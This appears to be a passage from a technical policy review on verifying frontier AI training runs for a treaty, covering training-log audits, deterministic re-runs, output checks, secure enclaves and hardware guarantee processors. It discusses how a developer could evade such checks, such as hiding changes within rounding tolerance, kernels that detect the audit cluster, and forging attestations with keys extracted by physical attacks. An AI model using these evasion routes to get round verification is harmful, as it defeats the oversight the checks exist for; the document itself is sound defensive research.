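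Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 snapshots. They also tested the memory effect on published snapshots of three Pythia models with up to a billion weights.

| Simulated cheating | Result |
|---|---|
| The log joins two different runs | The weights jump at the seam, and later snapshots show no memory of the earlier text |
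| The log contains invented snapshots | These show no memory of the logged text, even with a 1% sample |
| The prover skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the text in a stretch | The estimate of skipped text separates all three from honest training |
| The prover secretly adds 50% more similar text, or 5% computer code, to one stretch | The memory test finds nothing, but the weights change unusually much, and a re-run confirms the cheating |

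The memory and ordering tests use 1.3% as much compute as the training. For Meta's run, that would be about 400,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on a thousand chips, not counting any re-runs.

The tests are weakest against secret additions of training data, the most important form of cheating under a treaty. A verifier can't measure a model's memory of text that the verifier doesn't have, so it has to re-run the stretch of training where the text was added. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a prover could add a modest amount of data to a few stretches without being caught. Their tests would also miss small direct edits to the weights. The researchers did not test combinations of several forms of cheating, or a false learning rate that disguises unusual changes.

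The memory effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The seed also can't be computed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data from those attempts don't exist before training starts. This limitation matters more now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a standard stage in training leading models.

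*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of training data to test whether one party's model descends from another party's logged run. The paper works with ordered datasets of 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens and with models that others have since fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). A verifier might use such a test to link a deployed model to a declared run.

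### Auditing a computation in blocks

Much recent work is on reducing the computation that re-runs need. *Verde* (2025) describes how to settle a dispute between two parties that ran the same training program and got different results. A referee compares the hashes of their snapshots and finds the first pair that differ. The two parties repeat only the training between that snapshot and the one before it, saving snapshots more often, and continue in this way until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single update. With 100 snapshots per round, they repeat less than 1.1% of the training. Three rounds would narrow the 1.15 million updates in Meta's run to one or two.

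No rival state would repeat a whole foreign training run, but a shared facility could use this procedure to locate the cause of a failed check. The procedure works only if honest hashes match exactly, so the re-run must reproduce every bit. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, presents a model whose training anyone can reproduce this way on ordinary hardware, because Gensyn published all its data, snapshots and code.

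*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) presents AFTune, a system that goes further in protecting the prover. It is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune the company's proprietary model. The company won't reveal the model's weights, so the checks run in a secure enclave on the company's premises. The enclave on the test machine had 16 GB of memory, too little to train a large model, so AFTune divides the work into blocks.

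1. A block covers a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few consecutive updates, for example four layers for eight updates.
2. During training, the company records everything that crosses a block's edges. This includes the activations (intermediate results passing from layer to layer), the gradients passing back, and the weights and optimiser averages before and after.
3. The chips hash these records. The company sends the hashes to the customer and keeps the records.
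4. The customer picks some blocks. The enclave confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats the computation in each block, and reports whether the results agree within a tolerance.

Each block's inputs are the outputs of neighbouring blocks. The chain ends at the customer's own data and a hash of the original model. The company must publish this hash before it signs any contract.

The costs below are for fine-tuning on 2,048 examples.

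| Model | Block size (layers × updates) | Extra training time | Storage | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

These figures are for a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which keeps two running averages per weight, the extra time for the smaller model rose from 21% to 33% at a block size of 4 × 8, and the larger model no longer fitted on the test machine.

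Sampling works better when the cheating affects more blocks. If the company skips a quarter of the updates, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of detecting it. If it tampers with a tenth of the weights at a single point in training, checking half the blocks has only a 50% chance. Jin and colleagues also tested whether a company could hide harmful changes to the weights within the tolerance, and found that such changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors.

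AFTune is still far from handling a run like Meta's. The larger model it was tested on has 14 billion weights, about 1/29 as many as Meta's, and fine-tuning is a tiny job compared with the original training. Storage would be the first obstacle. Meta's model has 126 layers, each of which passes on 16,384 numbers per token. With four layers per block, the activations and gradients at the block edges would take up about 34 exabytes over the whole run, about 140 times Meta's storage.

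A treaty would also remove one of the two fixed points in the chain, because the training data would belong to the prover. The prover would have to commit to the data beforehand, as Choi and colleagues propose. The original model would need its own training log; otherwise the prover could hide forbidden training in it.

### Why the prover should commit during training

A prover that hands over its log only at the end already knows the final weights and can adjust any record until they all fit together. If it has to publish a hash of its records every day, it commits to the first day's history before it knows what the final weights will be. A state that wanted to pass off a forbidden run as a harmless one would then need a convincing false history ready each day, and could not revise it later. Fang and colleagues similarly point out that a prover must create its whole dataset before committing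 to it, including the parts that nobody will check.

*SciCheck* (2026) combines such commitments with random checks. At the end of each epoch, the prover puts the hashes of its snapshots into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger. A random number generated only after that, for example from the next block of a blockchain, determines which stretches of training the verifier will re-run. The verifier judges the error relative to how far the weights moved, much as Fang and colleagues recommended. The prover keeps the selected stretches and deletes the rest.

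With a snapshot every 1,000 updates and a daily draw, this would have let Meta hold about 60 terabytes of unsampled snapshots at any time instead of 4.7 petabytes. AFTune's much larger records would fill Meta's storage in about half a day, so they would need a draw every few hours. But deleting snapshots conflicts with Shavit's scheme, because inspectors may later find on a chip a fingerprint that only a deleted snapshot could explain. A treaty would have to specify how long the prover keeps its records.

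Jin and colleagues recommend starting the checks only after training has finished, because the prover might otherwise learn from the enclave's activity which blocks the customer tends to choose. Under a treaty, waiting that long could be too late. Drawing every sample uniformly from fresh randomness, as *SciCheck* does, largely avoids the risk of checking during training, because past draws then give no clue about the next one.

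*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger of hashes for every training step. It acknowledges that an auditor can use the ledger to confirm that the records are intact, but not that the computation was correct. *Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to narrow this gap with a compact "tape" that the trainer records during the run. Checking the tape should take substantially less work than repeating the run, though it still grows in proportion to the run's length.

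Commitments also don't cover a second run that the prover never logged. Baker and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which re-runs must reproduce values that the prover did not choose, such as those recorded by chips or by devices on the network cables. They also suggest checking whether the snapshots improve at the rate predicted by scaling laws, the known relationships between computation and performance. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that a log is the only feasible one that could have produced the weights found on the chips, but no published method proves this.

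### What a log reveals, and whom each side must trust

A complete log contains nearly everything that a developer needs to hide, and re-running only a sample of the updates can still expose much of it. If the verifier in the experiments by Jia and colleagues re-ran five single updates per epoch, or 1.3% of all updates, it would see about 92% of the training images over 200 epochs, according to their formula. A run that uses each text only once would expose a much smaller share of its data. But even one snapshot from late in training puts the weights at risk, because it is almost the finished model.

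| Scheme | What the verifier receives | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Whom or what the prover trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Snapshots, settings and the data for the selected updates | Its own re-run, and the assumption that forging is expensive | The verifier |
| Choi and colleagues | The complete log | Its own re-run, and tests without a proof of security | The verifier, or a cluster that both sides accept |
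| Jin and colleagues | Hashes and the results of the checks | The enclave's maker, and the published hash of the original model | The enclave's maker, and the program that runs inside it |

Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work but suggest using hashes and a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's scheme. Even then, regular commitments would reveal when a run started, how fast it progressed and when it paused. Separate hashes for every block would also show roughly how many layers the model has and how many updates the prover has made. A prover could conceal most of this by publishing a single root at fixed times, whether or not it was training.

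## Making a re-run give the same numbers

Every check of a training log ends by comparing the recorded weights with weights from a re-run. These can differ even if no one cheated and both clusters ran the same code on the same data, because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result.

### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4.

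- If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1230 again.
- If it adds the two small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8 and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Real formats use binary digits and usually keep more of them, but the order of addition can still change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

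Each number in a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. A chip splits such a sum among its cores, adds the parts separately and then combines them. Several things affect the order:

- **The chip.** Models differ in the number of cores and the size of their memories, so the software divides the work differently.
- **The kernel.** A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Different software versions contain different kernels, and a library may choose among them by rules that its maker keeps secret.
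- **The batch layout.** A kernel may split its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. Spreading a batch over more chips also changes the order.
- **Timing.** Some kernels add each core's part as soon as that core finishes. In language models this mainly affects the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

If the machine, the software and the batch stay the same, only timing can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got the same bits each time. Most of the variation therefore comes from settings that a prover could record and a verifier could copy.

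Finding all of these settings can take some investigation. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a language model's repeated run on an Nvidia GH200 matched the original exactly at only 30% of positions in the text. Turning on the standard software setting for deterministic results made no difference. The cause was one library's attention kernel, and disabling that kernel made every position match.

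### Growing differences and the choice of tolerance

Each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, so rounding differences carry over. For a single weight, let e be the difference between the original run and the re-run. After one more update the difference is roughly

(1 − ηh)e + r,

where η is the learning rate, r is the new rounding error, and h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. Small positive curvature shrinks the old difference, and negative curvature enlarges it. If ηh were −0.01 throughout, a difference would grow 145-fold in 500 updates, a typical stretch to re-run in Shavit's scheme.

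Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024) observed this drift between types of chip even with identical software versions, random seeds and deterministic settings. The distance between the final models averaged 1.1, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in a different order. The drift was small, but a change in only one weight per billion would alter 405 weights in Meta's model, and the hashes would not match.

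Proof-of-Learning tolerates small differences between runs, but a tolerance that is too strict fails honest provers, and one that is too loose hides tampering. Jin and colleagues found that tampering could go undetected when they checked a finished model's answers computed in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Ordinary rounding errors were often about as large as deliberate changes to the model's intermediate results that altered its answer. Switching to 32-bit numbers made the rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which made the changes detectable.

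In their training tests, harmful changes to the weights stood out, but a patient prover could stay within the tolerance at every update and let small changes add up. Independent rounding errors partly cancel, so their total grows roughly in proportion to √n over n updates, while the total of changes in a constant direction grows in proportion to n. After 10,000 updates, the deliberate changes could add up to a hundred times the accumulated rounding error, even though each one looked like a rounding error. Checking longer stretches of training would help reveal this pattern, but honest differences also grow with the length of the stretch. Requiring an exact match avoids the problem because it leaves no tolerance to exploit.

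### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues obtained exactly matching results on different types of chip. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model and can ask an auditor to repeat the training. They call the approach optimistic because the auditor repeats the training only if the client is suspicious. If the auditor's hashes differ from the company's, the two search for the first snapshot on which they disagree, much as in *Verde*.

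The method works as follows.

1. The trainer computes in a more precise format than the finished model needs, for example 64-bit instead of 32-bit.
2. After each layer, it rounds the results to the coarser format. Differences in the order of addition affect only the last few digits, so rounding nearly always removes them.
3. Sometimes a result falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. With rounding to whole numbers, the trainer's chip might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor's computes 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded such results up or down.
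4. The auditor follows the log. Here the log says "down", so the auditor changes its 3 to a 2.

The trainer logs a rounding direction only if the result is further than a threshold τ from its rounded value, and otherwise writes "ignore". This prevents errors when the two chips' results fall on either side of a rounded value. For example, the trainer's chip may compute 2.0001, which rounds down to 2, while the auditor's chip computes 1.9999, which rounds up to 2. If the trainer had logged "down", the auditor would wrongly round 1.9999 to 1.

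Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, which they trained from scratch, and on GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. They used Nvidia's A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti chips. Every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights with the log, but rounding without it did not.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
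|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer, with logging | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |

The GPT-2 log took up less than 1/140 of the space needed to save the weights at every step. Almost all of it turned out to be unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step. But nobody knows in advance which numbers will need correcting.

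A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, but this would only let them choose between two neighbouring values when the auditor's result lies near the halfway point between them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

The method would be hard to apply to a run like Meta's. At 1.6 bits per entry, logging just one output per layer in each direction would take about 13 exabytes before compression, over fifty times Meta's storage. The method also gives up low-precision arithmetic, which provides much of AI chips' speed. Srivastava and colleagues had not yet adapted it to training spread over many chips. The method is still evidence that exact agreement between different chips is possible.

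### Fixing the order of addition

Later work has mostly tried to prevent the differences by making every kernel add in a fixed order. Much of this work began with serving, where the batch changes as users come and go. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests share the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request gave identical outputs.

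That first version was 61.5% slower than normal serving. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. LMSYS also ran reinforcement learning twice on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, and got identical training curves. The data seed of Choi and colleagues can't cover reinforcement learning, but this result means a verifier could check it by regenerating the model's attempts from the weights, the prompts and the random seeds.

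DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, wrote batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for both training and serving. It wanted to find hardware and software faults and keep the model's behaviour consistent between training and use. A treaty would be easier to implement if developers already had such software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the kernels' overhead as minimal, and *Detent* (November 2026) brings deterministic serving close to normal speed by ensuring that the choice of kernel doesn't depend on the batch.

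Ordinary training has a looser requirement than serving because the developer decides the batch sizes in advance. The kernels need only give the same result each time for the same batch. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the overhead of exact repetition because their proof system depends on it. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s.

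| Length of each training text (tokens) | Normal update | Deterministic update | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time went into the backward pass through attention, where cores have to wait to add their results in a fixed order. DASH, a newer scheduling method, reduces this extra time further. Meta trained mostly on texts of 8,192 tokens. If the 8.2% increase applied to Meta's run, determinism would have added about 2.5 million chip-hours, or six more days on all 16,384 chips.

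This may not carry over exactly to very large models, where several chips usually share the multiplication within each layer and then add their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast way of adding large results between chips in one server was not deterministic, and that the better of two deterministic alternatives had 64% less bandwidth. They estimate that this could make each update take 6–10% longer, but expect a smaller slowdown in practice because chips can compute while they communicate. They propose a special kernel to avoid the bandwidth loss, but have not yet tested the whole arrangement at scale.

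*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, and these results support that for two runs on the same kind of hardware. Repeating a run on different hardware is harder. To reproduce sums that Meta's run spread over 16,384 chips, each chip in a trusted cluster of 1,000 would have to do the work of several in turn and add the results in the original order. *Detent* cites a method called TBIK that keeps a model's outputs identical when a different number of chips share each layer. For different chip types, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites RepDL, a library that enforces the same rounding and order of operations on every machine. The paper also tries to reconstruct the order of addition inside closed libraries so that other software can imitate them. It would be simpler for a treaty to require the trusted cluster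 to use the same types of chip as the prover's.

### Checking outputs without an exact match

If the prover and the verifier can't use matching systems, the verifier can test whether the differences in their results look like ordinary rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for serving. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier with the seed, weights and prompt can work out which token the provider should have picked.

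Even with rounding differences, the verifier's choice matched the provider's for more than 98% of tokens. Where they differ, the test measures by how much:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ).

Here v is the token the verifier would have picked, and p is the one the provider reported. ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. If the verifier computes totals of 7.31 and 7.30 for two tokens, a tiny rounding error could reverse their order, so δ = 0.01 is harmless. A reported token with a total of 4.00 would be suspicious. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

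Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the two smaller ones, this is roughly how much text the verifier needed:

| What the provider changed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Rounded the weights to 4 bits, or used a wrong seed | 100–500 |
| Rounded stored attention data to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | At most a few thousand |

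With the largest model, the test did not reliably detect the change in temperature when the honest comparison data came from a mix of hardware, but it did when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's activations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. It also works better on matching hardware. To detect 8-bit attention data in the largest model with near-perfect accuracy, the verifier needed 0.28 bytes per token if both sides used H200 chips, but 7.25 if the provider used A100s.

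DiFR checks inference, not training. It could support a claim that a cluster only served finished models, and limit how much hidden information a prover can put into the models' outputs. A version for training would have to compare gradients or weight changes instead of tokens. Its designers would need to measure how much honest runs vary for each kind of hardware and stage of training. Each comparison would have to start from a recorded snapshot so that earlier differences don't accumulate. DiFR does something similar when it scores each token given the text that the provider actually produced.

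The hardest part would be proving that a prover can't hide a harmful change within the permitted variation. Small errors matter more in training than in inference, because a slightly wrong update remains in the weights instead of affecting a single answer. DiFR is also best at finding systematic changes across many outputs, whereas a forbidden intervention in training might affect only a few updates. Deterministic training looks like the safer choice for a treaty, even if it takes up several per cent of the chip time.

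### What the prover has to disclose

To reproduce an update exactly, the re-run needs the training log and a precise description of the system that computed the update. The specification by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes the chip model, kernel versions, number formats, order of addition, random seeds and division of work among chips. LMSYS had to choose an older attention kernel for training and fix the pattern in which chips exchanged their results. Even a shared seed may not be enough, because Srivastava and colleagues found that different chips produced different random numbers from the same seed once a program requested more than 40,960 at a time.

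A rival could learn a lot from this description. The division of work suggests the model's size and shape, and shows how the developer keeps thousands of chips busy. Any kernels the developer wrote itself may be among its most valuable trade secrets. The prover can keep the description secret by giving the verifier only a hash of it and loading the original into the trusted cluster, as with its other records. It can hardly hide the type of chip, though, because the trusted cluster needs the same type. If a Chinese developer trained on Chinese chips, the trusted cluster would have to include some, and American inspectors would have to trust those chips to compute correctly.

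Using the prover's own kernels creates another risk, because a kernel could detect that it is running in the trusted cluster and return the recorded answer. To guard against this, the cluster could also run some of the same operations with standard kernels that both sides have examined. Those results would match only approximately, so this check would again need a tolerance, but legitimate numerical differences would have little chance to grow over single operations.

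## Secure enclaves and purpose-built guarantee chips

Re-running part of a training run requires a second cluster, matching hardware and a safe way to bring secret records to it. Instead, the chips that do the training could produce evidence as they work by signing statements, called attestations, about what they are running. Nvidia's AI chips have been able to produce attestations since the H100, the chip in the running example. This ability is part of a feature Nvidia calls confidential computing, which creates a secure enclave spanning the AI chip and the server's main processor.

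### How a chip attests

Nvidia has published few details of the process. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of it on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software.

1. **Manufacture.** Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the chip, which leads through several other certificates to a root key that Nvidia controls.
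2. **Measured start-up.** The chip first runs a small program that nobody can alter. Each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it. The chip also hashes its firmware and mixes the hashes with the fused secret to create the key that will sign its reports.
3. **Encrypted links.** The AI chip and the enclave on the main processor agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys, which protect different kinds of traffic between them.
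4. **Firewall.** The chip shuts the server's owner out of its protected memory and nearly all of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues probed the registers, 99.78% of the fields returned zero.
5. **Signed report.** The chip sends the verifier a signed list of 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
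6. **Comparison.** The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of correct values for that firmware and compares them with the report.

The AI chip's signed report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the training program. The main processor's enclave, made by Intel or AMD, identifies the program in a separate signed report, which contains a hash of the software loaded into the enclave. A verifier therefore needs both reports and has to trust at least two companies.

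### A signed history of a training run

An attestation made at start-up shows only what a machine had loaded before training began. As Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), in *ExclaveFL*, point out, this is hard to connect with any claim about the finished model. Their system is for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data, and it adds a signed record for every later step. For a run like Meta's, the record of the stretch between two snapshots Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁ could be

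Rᵢ = Sign(H(P), H(Wᵢ), H(Dᵢ), H(Wᵢ₊₁)).

Here H is the hash function, P is the training program and Dᵢ is the data for that stretch. The verifier would check four things:

1. Every signature comes from a machine with a valid attestation.
2. Every record names the same agreed program.
3. The final weights in each record are the starting weights in the next.
4. The first record starts from the weights to which the prover committed, and the last one ends with the declared model.

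If all four hold, the records amount to a signed statement that this program turned this data into this model. The verifier sees only hashes, and nobody has to repeat any training, so rounding differences don't matter. With a snapshot every 1,000 updates, Meta's run would need about 1,150 records. In practice, each server would have to sign for its own shard of the model and for the gradients it exchanged with other servers. With eight chips per server, that would make about 2.4 million records, still far less data than the snapshots.

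A hash identifies a program only to someone who already knows the program, and the prover won't want to show its training code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests several ways to check the code without revealing it. Developers could be limited to approved functions, software could scan the code for forbidden operations, or the developer could give a specific reason why the run complies and have only that claim checked. A language model running at the prover's site could also read the code and logs and report only a verdict. That would keep the code secret, but the prover could keep rewriting forbidden code until the model passed it. Petrie and Aarne propose re-checking old logs whenever the checker improves, which would deter a prover that fears being caught later.

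The records also leave out any work done outside the enclave. A developer can turn off confidential computing or run other software that keeps no records. Enclaves can therefore help show that a declaration is true, but not that it is complete.

### Overheads and the size of a protected cluster

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, measured how running inside an enclave affects training performance. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs, from the generation after the H100, and ran each job with the enclave on and off.

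| Model | Time per update, enclave off | Time per update, enclave on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token. In all three cases the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between chips, while the arithmetic was as fast as before. A 13% slowdown would have added about 4 million chip-hours, or ten days, to Meta's run. Serving a finished model was only about 1–3% slower when Asad and Grunseid had configured the software well. Developers would also lose some of their tools, because Nvidia disables detailed performance measurements that could leak information from the enclave.

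An enclave covering eight chips is far smaller than a frontier training cluster, but it improves on the H100. When Gu and colleagues did their study, their eight-chip H100 server could run only one chip at a time in the enclave. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the fast links to neighbouring chips, and that the next generation encrypts both.

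Connecting many servers is harder. Normally a network card copies data straight into an AI chip's memory, but Nvidia blocks this when the enclave is on. The data must instead go through the main processors over an encrypted path, which Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 GB per second for each chip, a tenth of what a modern network card can carry. They did not measure training across several servers, so the 10–13% figures may not hold for 16,384 chips. A new standard, TDISP, is meant to let network cards and AI chips exchange data directly inside the protected area, but their server did not yet support it.

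According to Nvidia, its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the enclave to a whole rack, with confidential computing covering all 72 AI chips. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer it from the second half of 2026. A cluster of 16,384 chips would need 228 of these racks, and the traffic between racks would still need protection.

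### A prover that owns the building

In commercial use, an enclave protects a customer from the owner of the machine. Under a treaty, the owner is the prover. The enclave must prevent the prover from changing the program unnoticed or obtaining the keys that sign the reports, but it doesn't need to hide the weights, which the prover already knows. The prover controls physical access to the machine, has as much time as it needs to attack it, and may have help from a national laboratory.

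Nvidia's guarantees do not extend to such an opponent. Gu and colleagues write that the design is meant to resist an attacker who may control the server's software and tamper with traffic between the main processor and the AI chip. It does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package.

In 2025, *TEE.fail* and related projects used physical access to defeat several enclaves, including the Intel and AMD enclaves on which Nvidia's depends, with equipment that in one case cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD both published advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. The lack of a fix may be acceptable for a cloud company, which can lock its server rooms and vet its staff. But it leaves a verifier with very little assurance, because a prover with a stolen signing key could produce flawless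 records of training that never took place.

The verifier could make such forgery harder by rejecting any set of records that credits one chip with more work than it can do in a day. If the verifier also knew which chips belonged in which server, a prover would probably need keys from many machines to disguise a run on 16,384 chips. Inspectors would then have a better chance of finding a machine that showed signs of tampering.

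Guo and colleagues try to make the records less dependent on secrecy. Their "exclave" is an enclave that protects only the integrity of the computation. The owner can read everything inside it, and the signatures stay valid because the signing key never leaves a separate security processor. This suits a treaty, since the prover may see its own model. The full design needs small firmware changes that only the chipmaker can make, so they tested a slightly weaker version on existing AMD processors. It slowed federated training by less than 12%. The exclave still relies on the security processor to protect its key, and the prover would have physical access to that processor.

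### A root key that belongs to one company

Even an enclave that nobody could open would be hard for China to accept. Every Nvidia attestation depends on Nvidia's root key, and Nvidia also publishes the list of correct firmware values and decides which certificates to revoke. If the US government secretly compelled Nvidia to certify altered chips in an American cluster, their reports would look genuine to China. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates of properly working chips in a Chinese cluster, leaving the owner unable to prove anything with them. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips whose root key belonged to a Chinese company.

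The verifier can avoid some of this dependence. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports checking attestations offline against a local list of keys. They suggest that every party monitoring the factory should keep and publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists. But the lists don't show what a chip does after it passes its checks.

That question became a public dispute in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, but outsiders can do little to test its denial. The H20 is closely related to the H100, on which Gu and colleagues found 1,042 register fields that still returned values with the firewall on. They could not determine what all of these fields were for, and called on Nvidia to explain them. They also could not establish how the chip protects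 users' data and programs in transit, because the software responsible is closed. None of this is evidence of a backdoor, but a treaty would require China to accept the word of Nvidia, a company bound by American law, on these points.

### A small chip that both sides can inspect

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are an attempt to avoid relying on the AI chip's maker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for ARIA, a British research agency. The design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure goes through this processor, which checks it against agreed rules, encrypts what leaves, and signs statements about the work.

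The guarantee processor's design would be public. A company like Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of its main product, but the guarantee processor would contain no trade secrets and be small enough for both sides to study. It could also check the AI chip's work without any knowledge of the chip's internal design. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can re-check a random half a per cent or so of the chip's operations. If 574 of the chip's operations were falsified, the processor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

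The design includes a way to count the operations that went into a model, even when thousands of chips contributed:

1. Each chip is switched off and on again, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor then starts a new counter at zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every counter that contributed to the data.
3. The receiving guarantee processor merges this list with its own. If a counter appears in both, it keeps the higher value.
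4. The total for the finished model is the sum of all the counters in the list.

Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list instead shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. At 28 bytes per entry, a list for all 16,384 chips in Meta's run would be less than half a megabyte.

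The prover could try to reset the count by splitting one long run into several, as in Shavit's example, and loading the partly trained model into the cluster each time as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would allow large amounts of outside data into the cluster only if an auditor had checked where it came from or its hash had been on record for some time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers, who constantly bring in new data, so most would probably prefer the audit.

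Guarantee processors could combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the verifier wouldn't need to see the details. Petrie and colleagues also suggest comparing the total work recorded across a cluster with the cluster's capacity. In Meta's case, the 4.4 million chip-hours beyond the declared arithmetic would have to appear as idle time, repeated work or some other job. If every chip in a cluster had a guarantee processor, this comparison would address completeness as well as truthfulness. Chips without one would remain outside the system, as unlisted chips do in Shavit's scheme.

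### Where to put the guarantee processor

A guarantee processor placed closer to the AI chip's arithmetic units can observe more, but it also has to handle more data. Petrie and Aarne estimated the computing power needed to encrypt the traffic at three points on an H100.

| Link | Traffic per second | Computing power needed, as a share of the H100's |
|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 GB | about 0.5% |
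| To neighbouring AI chips | 900 GB | about 3% |
| To the chip's own memory | 3,000 GB | about 11% |

They consider the network card the most promising place to start. It already handles the traffic between servers, it often has encryption hardware, and a company other than the AI chip's maker can supply it. But it would miss traffic between chips within a server, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify the data the card reads from the AI chip's memory.

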